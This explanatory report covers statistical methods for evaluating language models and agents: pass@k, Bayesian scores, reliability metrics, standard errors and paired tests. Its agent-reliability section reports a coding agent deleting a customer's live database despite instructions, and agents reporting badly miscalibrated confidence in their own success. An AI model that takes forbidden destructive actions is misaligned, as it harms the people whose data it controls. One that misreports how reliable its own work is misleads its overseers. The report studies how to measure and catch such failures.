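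Potamitis and colleagues also divided up the variation in scores on individual items. About three quarters came from differences between benchmarks, systems and items, and from their interactions. Only about 1% came from whole runs going better or worse than others. They describe the remaining quarter as unexplained, but it is probably mostly within-item variance, since they already accounted for how well each system does on each item. Much of it cancels out in a benchmark's total score, because a system that is unlucky on one item may be lucky on another.

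Temperature again made little difference, with scores for three strategies varying about as much at zero as at 0.7. This may be because some strategies make random choices about which partial solutions to pursue. Clearer prompts and better programs for reading the answers raised average scores without reducing the variation. On the number puzzles, the search strategies scored higher and varied less when an exact check replaced the model's own evaluation of partial solutions. Low variation does not always mean good performance, since a strategy called ReAct scored zero on the sonnets every time in the temperature test.

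### A Bayesian score with a rule for ties

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few runs, and proposes a score based on each item's underlying probabilities of success.

The evaluator first sorts the answers into categories, such as wrong, partly right and right, and gives each category a weight. The prior treats every possible mix of category probabilities for an item as equally plausible (a uniform Dirichlet distribution). The runs then update it to a posterior, the distribution that combines the prior with the data. In practice, this amounts to adding one imaginary answer to every category. With *n* runs, *K* categories, *nⱼ* answers in category *j* and weight *wⱼ*, the item's score is

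*q = Σ wⱼ(nⱼ + 1) / (n + K)*

Suppose the weights are 0, 0.5 and 1, and five runs give one wrong answer, one partly right and three right. The score is (0 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4) / 8 = 0.625, while the plain average is 0.7. When answers are only right or wrong, the formula becomes (*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *c* is the number of right answers in *n* runs.

The model's overall score is the average of *q* over the items. With *m* items marked right or wrong, its posterior variance is

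*σ² = (1/m²) Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (n + 3)*

A 95% credible interval then extends about 1.96*σ* to either side of the score. It accounts only for random variation between runs, so it applies to benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy.

With this prior and the same number of runs for every model, the score ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. But the prior pulls each score towards 50%, because it treats every question as equally likely to be easy or hard. Suppose a model solves 27 of 30 questions in all five runs and never solves the other three. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its Bayesian score is 79%, with an interval from 74% to 83%. With 80 runs, the difference would be only about one point. Evaluators with few runs should therefore report average accuracy, for which Hariri and colleagues provide a matching standard deviation, *σ*(*n* + 2)/*n*.

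Hariri and colleagues first tested the method on 11 simulated models, each consisting of 30 biased coins, so that they knew the true ranking. The Bayesian score approached that ranking with fewer runs than pass@2, pass@4, pass@8 or pass^k. Distinguishing models with similar accuracies still took many runs. With 80 runs per question, two models with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% were ranked correctly only 84% of the time. Reaching 95% took about 199 runs.

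One simulation used an older model version's results as the prior for a new version. Up to four old runs per question improved the ranking when there were few new ones. Eight or more eventually made it worse, because the old results outweighed the new.

The main test with real models used four mathematics competitions, each with 30 questions, and 80 runs per question. Hariri and colleagues ranked 11 models and counted how many runs it took for the ranking to match the final one and stop changing. On HMMT 2025 this took 44 runs on average with the Bayesian score and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025 it took 27 runs with the Bayesian score and 49 with pass@k. On AIME 2025 the ranking often had not settled after 80 runs.

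To avoid ranking models on differences that may be due to chance, they compare each model with the next one down:

*z = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)*

Here *μ₁* and *μ₂* are the two models' scores. The models share a rank if *z* is below 1.645, the value at which their order has a 95% posterior probability of being right. Under this rule, 20 models occupied 11 ranks on AIME 2025, 13 on AIME 2024 and 14 on each of the other two competitions.

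Elsewhere Hariri and colleagues give a stricter rule, advising against declaring a winner when two credible intervals overlap. If *σ* is one percentage point for both models, the *z* rule separates them at a gap of 2.3 points, while their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 points. The *z* rule also compares only models next to each other in the ranking, so a long row of ties can give the same rank to two models that clearly differ.

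### When pass@k is the right quantity

In the competition test, Hariri and colleagues judged each metric by how quickly it reproduced the final ranking by average accuracy. This favours average accuracy, because pass@k estimates a different quantity. Suppose Model B solved 142 of the 200 items instead of 140. It would beat Model A on average accuracy, 71% to 70%, but lose on pass@5, 0.71 to 0.998. More runs would make both rankings more certain, but the rankings would still disagree. Hariri and colleagues also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its uncertainty, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one.

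Pass@k is the right quantity when someone will make *k* attempts and can recognize a success. For example, a mathematician who uses Lean to check proofs can discard any number of failed ones. Pass@k also suits some safety tests, since an attacker who can keep trying to get past a model's safeguards needs only one success. Developers can compare pass@k with average accuracy to find tasks that a model solves inconsistently. However, Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k doesn't predict how much further training will help.

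A user who cannot recognize the right answer and picks an attempt at random gets only average accuracy, however many attempts the model makes. Pass@k is especially misleading for multiple-choice questions, because guessing at random among four options gives a pass@5 of 76%. Even when the user has a checker, extra attempts take time and money, and if a programmer's tests sometimes accept faulty programs, each attempt is another chance for a faulty one to pass.

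## Reliability metrics for deciding whether to deploy an agent

A company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds needs to know how often it succeeds, whether it copes when a payment system goes down, whether it can tell when it has probably made a mistake, and how much damage its mistakes do. Agent reliability covers the last three properties, as distinct from average accuracy.

Evaluators reported measures besides accuracy before agents were common. In 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the first evaluation covered 30 models and 42 scenarios. For 16 core scenarios, it reported accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM was designed for models that answer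 in text, but an agent can also delete a file or charge a customer. Stanford stopped adding evaluations to HELM's official leaderboards in June 2026.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge reliability, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored so that 1 is best:

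| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome on every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | accuracy despite tool failures; despite changed data formats; despite reworded instructions |
| Predictability | calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | compliance with rules; severity of violations |

If *p* is the agent's probability of success on a task, then

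*outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²*

Outcome consistency equals one minus four times the average within-item variance, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the agent solves the item. This puts run-to-run variation on a more readable scale, where an item scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Model A, which solves every item with probability 0.7, scores 0.16, while Model B, which always solves the same 70% of items and fails the rest, scores 1.

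Estimating *p* from a few runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, using the observed success rates in the formula would give Model A about 0.33 on average. The February 2026 version of the paper also contained a faulty formula, which gave the same score to every task with mixed results, whether the agent succeeded in three of five runs or four. A later version acknowledges the mistake.

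The robustness metrics are ratios, for example

*fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults*

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% when tools fail scores 0.90, the ratio of the second rate to the first. Rabanser and colleagues cap this ratio at 1, so even an agent unaffected by faults will score slightly below 1 on average, because random variation between runs can push its score below 1 but not above it.

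For predictability, the agent states after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. The evaluator groups the *N* results into bands of similar confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each band:

*calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|*

Here *n_b* is the number of results in band *b*. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

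An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures. If Models A and B both report 70% confidence every time, both are perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from that figure which results to check. Model B could do better by reporting 100% on the items it always solves and 0% on the others. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result, reflects both calibration and this ability to discriminate. Subtracting it from 1 gives 0.79 for a constant 70% and 1 for Model B's item-specific reports.

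The two safety metrics are

*compliance = share of tasks without a rule violation*

*severity score = 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation*

A task's severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether its worst violation was low, medium or high. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because they think a company should treat severe violations as a reason not to deploy an agent, whatever its other scores.

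### Reliability improved less than accuracy

The February study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 18 months. Each worked as an agent on two benchmarks. The study used 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. It also used the airline part of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, in which the agent changes and cancels bookings. The agents attempted every task five times under the same conditions, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. Further tests changed the instructions, data formats or tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan count 500 benchmark runs in total in their blog post *New Paper*. They chose the metrics before running the experiments, which made it harder to pick metrics that favoured their conclusion.

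Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same company. The later version of the study, which covered 15 models released up to May 2026, reached the same overall conclusion.

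Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy partly because most models already scored close to 1 for tool failures and changed data formats, which left two of the score's three robustness metrics little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years, but the researchers don't expect that because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

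Agents handled timeouts and server errors well but often lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. But the test of tool failures was fairly mild. It introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the software retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten would persist through all three retries, so a failure would reach the agent in roughly 2% of its calls.

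The rewordings, by contrast, affected every task and included typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Romanou and colleagues found that typos lowered most models' scores much more than clean paraphrases did. The results show that agents can handle occasional tool failures, but not that wording is the greater danger in real use.

### Wrong answer keys and misplaced confidence

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. The same team's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University, 2026) explains that such errors distort measures of confidence more than measures of accuracy. If an agent solves a task and is rightly confident, a wrong answer key makes it look overconfident.

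Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, its measured accuracy falls to 72%, and it appears overconfident by 18 percentage points. Faulty keys can also make an agent's discrimination look worse, because correct answers given with high confidence are marked wrong. Outcome consistency may not reveal the problem, since an agent that gives the same correct answer to a faulty task is marked wrong on every run. When the Princeton team removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

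Wrong keys were only part of the explanation, since the later version of the study still describes all the agents as severely overconfident on τ-bench. Most agents' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, calibration was better, but discrimination had mostly worsened in newer models.

On a different kind of task, agents were underconfident. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, gave five agents 39 CORE-Bench tasks, which involve running a scientific paper's code to reproduce its results. The agents used OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and attempted each task five times. They succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number was not correlated with whether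 they succeeded.

None of the five agents appeared to separate successes from failures better than chance. That result is uncertain, because a 93% success rate leaves only about 14 failed runs per agent. Several of the researchers also worked on the original study, so this is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. Still, the difference between the benchmarks suggests that a company can't use an agent's record on one kind of work to correct its confidence on another.

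A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new papers, objects that the wording of the question can influence the confidence a model reports. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most users of commercial models have no practical alternative to asking the model, because they can't see its internal probabilities. Their results therefore apply to the confidence an agent reports in its own work, and a separate checker might detect failures better.

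### Rare and severe failures

In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to make such changes. Average accuracy would count that as one failure, the same as putting a file in the wrong folder. The two safety metrics distinguish how often an agent breaks a rule from how much harm it does, but combining them brings back the problem:

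*safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − severity score)*

Suppose one agent commits 20 minor violations in 200 tasks and another commits four of the most severe kind. The first scores 0.975 and the second 0.98, so the more dangerous agent ranks higher.

The severity weights contribute to this, because the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. GPT-4o, the judge in the study, rates severity from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe the exposure of personal data as high severity (6 to 8), but the final calculation treats those scores as medium. The PREreview reviewer also points out that nobody knows how accurately the judge assesses harm. Deployers should therefore examine each severe violation as well as the average.

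Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A small test may contain none of the catastrophic ones. If an agent fails with probability *f*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *f* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n*

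After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. At 10,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 failures a day. If an agent deletes something important once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing it.

Rabanser and colleagues think agents that work alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering. At the same level of confidence, demonstrating 99.9% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999% would take about 300,000. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without one.

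The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Five runs without a failure on each of the 26 airline tasks give 130 runs and an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate. But if success depends almost entirely on the task, repeating a task adds little information, and 26 tasks without a failure give an upper bound of 11%.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have identified the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release. But they didn't test the Replit agent, and a few hundred runs could easily have missed a rare deletion.

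Monitoring after release can add evidence if someone records how much the agent was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with California's reports on self-driving test cars. Companies rank differently by the total number of times their cars left autonomous mode than by the number of times per mile driven. For agents, hours of work or the number of tool calls could replace miles.

### Whether reliability is independent of accuracy

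Rabanser and colleagues describe the four dimensions as independent of capability, but their formulas don't fully separate the two. An agent with average accuracy *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2*a* − 1)²:

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

The highest possible consistency is 1 at any accuracy, so Models A and B have the two most extreme values possible at 70% accuracy. When accuracy is close to 100%, agents can differ only slightly in consistency. Nadgir and colleagues found that more accurate agents were also more consistent, but the formula alone guarantees a consistency of at least 0.74 at 93% accuracy.

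At lower accuracies, improving an agent can make it less consistent. If an agent that always failed a task starts succeeding in three runs out of ten, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.16. This may be one reason reliability rose more slowly than accuracy in the study. The Brier measure also depends on accuracy. If an agent always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, it scores 0.75 when it is right half the time and 0.91 when it is right 90% of the time.

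An agent that fails every task also has perfect outcome consistency. Consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones, because the company can find the tasks the agent always gets wrong and give them to someone else. But the metric is useful only alongside accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend reporting the two together.

They answer the objection that reliability is redundant by pointing out that it is redundant only at perfect accuracy. They are clearly right about agents like Models A and B. As accuracy approaches 100%, outcome consistency adds less information, but a company still needs to know how severe the remaining failures are and whether the agent can flag them.

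### Setting requirements before deployment

Two agents with different strengths can get the same overall score. An agent that scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.6 for predictability and 0.9 for robustness averages 0.80, as does one that scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. The PREreview reviewer criticizes the equal weights and asks whether correlated metrics count the same strength twice. Rabanser and colleagues leave users free to change the weights or drop a metric. For example, someone who wants fresh ideas from a brainstorming tool wouldn't want it to be consistent.

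A company can avoid choosing weights by setting a minimum for each metric. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the metrics separate and fixing the minimums before the runs. A strong result on one metric then can't make up for an unacceptable result on another, and nobody can lower a minimum after seeing the scores. With few runs, an agent may still meet a minimum by luck, so the company should check that the lower end of the confidence interval meets it too.

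The minimums should be stricter when no person reviews the agent's work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful to a programmer who checks each change, but it could be unacceptable if it changed customer accounts unsupervised.

Published scores aren't enough to decide whether to deploy an agent, because GAIA and τ-bench cover few of the jobs companies might give it, and the study used only one harness per benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the CORE-Bench tasks with OpenAI's Codex as the harness and 51% with a different one. A company therefore has to test the complete agent on its own tasks and repeat the affected tests when the model, prompt or tools change.

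A company can improve some aspects of an agent's reliability without a better model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces inconsistent results partly to ambiguous task descriptions, which the company can rewrite. Pan and colleagues add two dimensions to the original four: whether people can detect and reverse a failure, and whether they can audit and restrict what the agent does. If the company keeps backups and requires approval for every deletion, a mistaken attempt to delete a database may waste only a few minutes.

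## Error bars for one model and tests between two

A company that sets a minimum score for an agent needs to know how far the measured score could be from the true one. Anyone comparing two models needs to know whether a two-point lead could be due to chance. Miller gives formulas for both problems, most of them long established in other sciences.

### The standard error of a mean score

Miller treats a benchmark's *n* items as independent random draws from a larger population. The variance of a sum of independent marks is the sum of their variances, *n* × Var(*s*). Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides the variance by *n*², which leaves Var(*s*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root of that:

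*SE = √[Var(s) / n]*

If every mark is 0 or 1 and a share *p* of them are 1, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For the earlier example of 80% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. This formula doesn't work when items can earn partial credit. Miller found that the technical report on Llama 3 used it for such scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide. The usual 95% interval also relies on the average of many marks being roughly normally distributed, so it can be inaccurate on small benchmarks.

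Each mark is the item's average *xᵢ* plus a chance deviation *εᵢ*, so the variance has a between-item part and a within-item part. If an evaluator runs each item *K* times and averages the marks, only the within-item part shrinks:

*SE = √[(between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n]*

Models A and B are the two extremes. Model A, with its 70% chance on every item, has a between-item variance of 0 and a within-item variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For Model B, which always solves the same 140 of the 200 items, the two figures are reversed. Their standard errors, in percentage points, are:

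| | One run per item | Ten runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, generalized accuracy | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Model B, generalized accuracy | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Model A, benchmark accuracy | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Model B, benchmark accuracy | 0 | 0 |

Nine more runs average out most of the random variation in Model A's score. They add no information about Model B, because the only uncertainty in its score comes from which items are in the benchmark. Model B's accuracy on those particular items has no sampling error.

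An evaluator who pools the ten runs and treats them as 2,000 independent marks gets a standard error of 1.0 for both models. That is less than a third of the true standard error for Model B's generalized accuracy. The correct procedure is to average each item's runs and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages.

Most models fall between A and B. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, which gives a between-item variance of 1/12 and a within-item variance of 1/6. Two runs per item cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

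Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected enough repeated runs to estimate how the variance for real agents splits within and between items. They ran six combinations of model and harness ten times each, at two temperature settings, on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. One agent, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, so about half of the variance was within items. Ten runs would lower the standard error for generalized accuracy to about 1.6 points, and no number of runs would bring it much below 1.5.

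When a model answers multiple-choice questions with a single letter, evaluators can use the probability it assigns to the correct letter as *xᵢ* instead of running each question repeatedly. This eliminates the within-item variance. This method doesn't work for models that reason before they answer.

### Why not set the temperature to zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove within-item variance unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting.

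Suppose a model's chances of success on the items of a true/false test are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always succeeds on items where its chance was above 50% and always fails on the rest. The within-item variance falls from 1/6 to 0, but the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, so the standard error after one run is unchanged, but further runs can no longer reduce it.

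Lowering the temperature to zero can also shift the score. If the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions, it averages 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

Wang (2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*) found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. In comparisons between models, most of the variance was between items at a temperature of 0.2 and within items at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of zero didn't make any of their six agents more consistent from run to run. With a simpler harness, it also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a developer who used it to reduce noise would have badly underestimated the agent.

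### Items that belong together

The formulas so far assume that items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, allow for this by adding a term to the usual variance:

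*SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)*

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items *i* and *j* in the same group, and *s̄* is the overall average. If the model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, the two brackets usually have the same sign, so the products add up to a positive total. If results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the usual standard error is right.

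Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so these ratios imply a large loss of information. DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 give about as much as 700. RACE-H's questions are also grouped, but its ratio is small, so evaluators have to calculate the correction for each benchmark.

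### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose Model C scores 70% and Model D 64% on the same 200 items, with one run each:

| | D right | D wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C right | 116 | 24 | 140 |
| C wrong | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

Someone who knows only the two totals has to treat the scores as independent. The standard errors are 3.2 and 3.4 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 3.4²), or 4.7 points. The 95% interval for Model C's lead runs from −3.2 to 15.2 points, which includes zero, so the models might be equally good.

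A paired analysis instead subtracts one model's mark from the other's on each item. The difference is +1 on 24 items, −1 on 12 and 0 on the remaining 164. The average is still 6 points, but the variance of the differences is only 36/200 − 0.06² = 0.176. The standard error is √(0.176/200), or 3.0 points, and the interval runs from 0.2 to 11.8. It is narrower because a hard selection of items lowers both models' scores, and that shared bad luck cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In general,

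*paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × Cov(x_C, x_D) / n*

where the covariance measures how far the two models find the same items easy or hard.

The interval only just excludes zero, and an exact test finds no significant difference at the 0.05 threshold. McNemar's test uses only the 36 disagreements, each of which would be like a coin toss if the models were equally good. The test's usual approximation gives a p-value of 0.046 for the 24 to 12 split, but the exact probability of a split at least that uneven is 0.065. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a similar case on a public leaderboard, where Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 items. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test 0.054. Results this close to the threshold are weak evidence of a difference under either test.

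Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show that counting wins can mislead. Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, because MATH has 5,000 items, while HumanEval has only 164 and MGSM's items are related to one another.

Paired tests require each model's result on each item. Developers usually already have these results, but unless they publish them, outsiders can only make the weaker, unpaired comparison.

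### How many items a small gap needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real gap of a given size. For a paired test with a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of items required is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / gap²*

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If two models disagree on 18% of items, as C and D do, and the true gap is 2 points, the variance is 0.18 − 0.02² and the test needs about 3,500 items. Detecting a 1-point gap would take about four times as many.

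Reliably detecting Model C's 6-point lead would take about 385 items. With 200, a true 6-point gap would be statistically significant in only about half of repeated evaluations.

Repeated runs can stand in for some of the missing items. With *K* runs per item for each model, Miller's version of the formula uses

*variance = between-item variance of the difference + (within-item variance of C + within-item variance of D) / K*

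Miller applies it to a benchmark of 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond. The example assumes that each model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The smallest gap detectable with 80% power falls from 13.2 points with one run per item to 7.5 with ten. These figures are slightly too high because of an arithmetic error. The example uses 1/9 for the between-item variance of the difference, but its assumptions give 1/12. The corrected gaps are 12.9 and 6.8 points, and the smallest detectable gap would still be 5.7 points with unlimited runs. The same error affects the estimate that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items when there is no within-item variance; the correct number is about 730.

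Small benchmarks therefore can't separate models that are close together. *The Verification Tax* (2026) reports that published GPQA-Diamond scores couldn't distinguish the models in any of three pairs, which involved older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

Even large benchmarks can have too few items to reliably detect small gaps between models. Kotawala made 40 comparisons between five small open models on four benchmarks, and called a gap unresolved if detecting one of that size with 80% power would take more items than the benchmark has. All seven gaps of up to 2 points were unresolved, and all 23 gaps above 5 points were resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved. An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant in one test, but it has a good chance of not being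 significant in the next.

The count rose to six when Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups of related items. For equal groups of *m* items, clustering multiplies the variance by

*1 + (m − 1) × r*

where *r* is the correlation between differences on two items in the same group. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, *r* was only 0.036, but with about 859 items per subject it multiplied the variance by more than 30. The number of items needed to detect their 6.6-point gap rose from 432 to 13,621. This correction matters for a claim about new subjects. Someone interested only in more questions from the same 14 subjects doesn't need it.

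Evaluators can also get the sample size wrong by misusing a standard calculator. Several common tools return the number of items for two separate groups. If evaluators multiply that number by one minus the correlation between the models to convert it for a paired test, they get about half the correct number. In Kotawala's example, they would plan for 515 items when they need 1,028.

For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator keeps the items fixed and needs enough runs instead. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. The usual sample-size formula gives the same numbers if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run.

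### Noise measured across many pairs of models

The value of pairing and repeated runs depends on how similar real models are, which Wang measured for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. Wang calls the variation between items data noise, the variation within items prediction noise, and the two together total noise. For a pair of models, the same split applies to the difference between their marks:

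*total variance of the difference = data variance + prediction variance*

Measuring the two parts separately takes several answers per item. Some leaderboards published only one answer per item, which was enough to measure the total. Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

With only a few runs per item, data noise is easy to overestimate. If Model A runs five times on each item, its item averages will have a variance of about 0.21/5 = 0.042, even though every item is equally hard for it. Subtracting the within-item variance divided by *K* corrects this. In a test with five answers per problem, omitting the correction produced errors of about 70% in the estimated data variance, even with 2,000 problems.

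One finding is that total noise is predictable. For most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models of similar accuracy was close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score:

*SE(C − D) ≈ SE(C)*

For Models C and D, the paired standard error is 3.0 points, and Model C's own standard error is 3.2 points. Readers who have only the two totals and the number of items can use this rule to judge a published gap.

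The rule doesn't hold for every pair of models. If two models both had an independent 70% chance of solving each item, the standard error would be √2 times what the rule gives, and if they always solved exactly the same items, it would be zero. Wang explains the intermediate value with a simple theory. Models of similar ability tend to have similar chances of solving any given item, and most of those chances are near 0 or 1. If a model's average accuracy is *p* and its chances follow the U-shaped Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, the prediction variance of the difference is exactly *p*(1 − *p*).

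The other main finding is that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. Differences in difficulty between items mostly cancel, while each model's luck on each run doesn't. Averaging several runs therefore helps a paired comparison much more than it helps a single model's score. For two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the gap needed for significance is:

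| | One run | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training methods that started from the same model. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference, while a paired analysis gave a gap of 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging the results over five successive versions of each model raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

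Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Such intervals suit benchmark accuracy but are too narrow for generalized accuracy.

However, when models are close to random guessing, their results are more independent and the total noise is larger than the rule predicts. All the data come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and Wang did not account for groups of related items.

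With enough runs, a tiny gap can also become statistically significant. Suppose two models have a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly. Many runs would show that the second is better, but a user who took the most common of many answers to each question would score nearly 100% with either. Evaluators can avoid overstating such results by testing whether the gap exceeds a margin that matters in practice. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) suggest two points as an example in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*.

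### Ranking many models at once

A test at the 5% significance level will wrongly show a difference between two equally good models one time in twenty. A leaderboard involves many comparisons, so the chance of at least one false difference is much higher. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared items and tested all six pairs. At least one difference was significant in 19% of the simulations, compared with the 26% expected if the six tests had been independent.

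The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six pairs, each p-value must be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. This lowered the rate of false findings in the simulation to 4%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes detects more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. If C and D were two of four models on a leaderboard, their p-value of 0.046 would fail under Bonferroni and would pass under Holm's method only if the other five pairs all passed first, because it is below only the last threshold, 0.05.

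Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, where their scores ranged from 24% to 29%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. One of those three was not significant in an equally defensible analysis, where its p-value was 0.0034 and the threshold was 0.0033.

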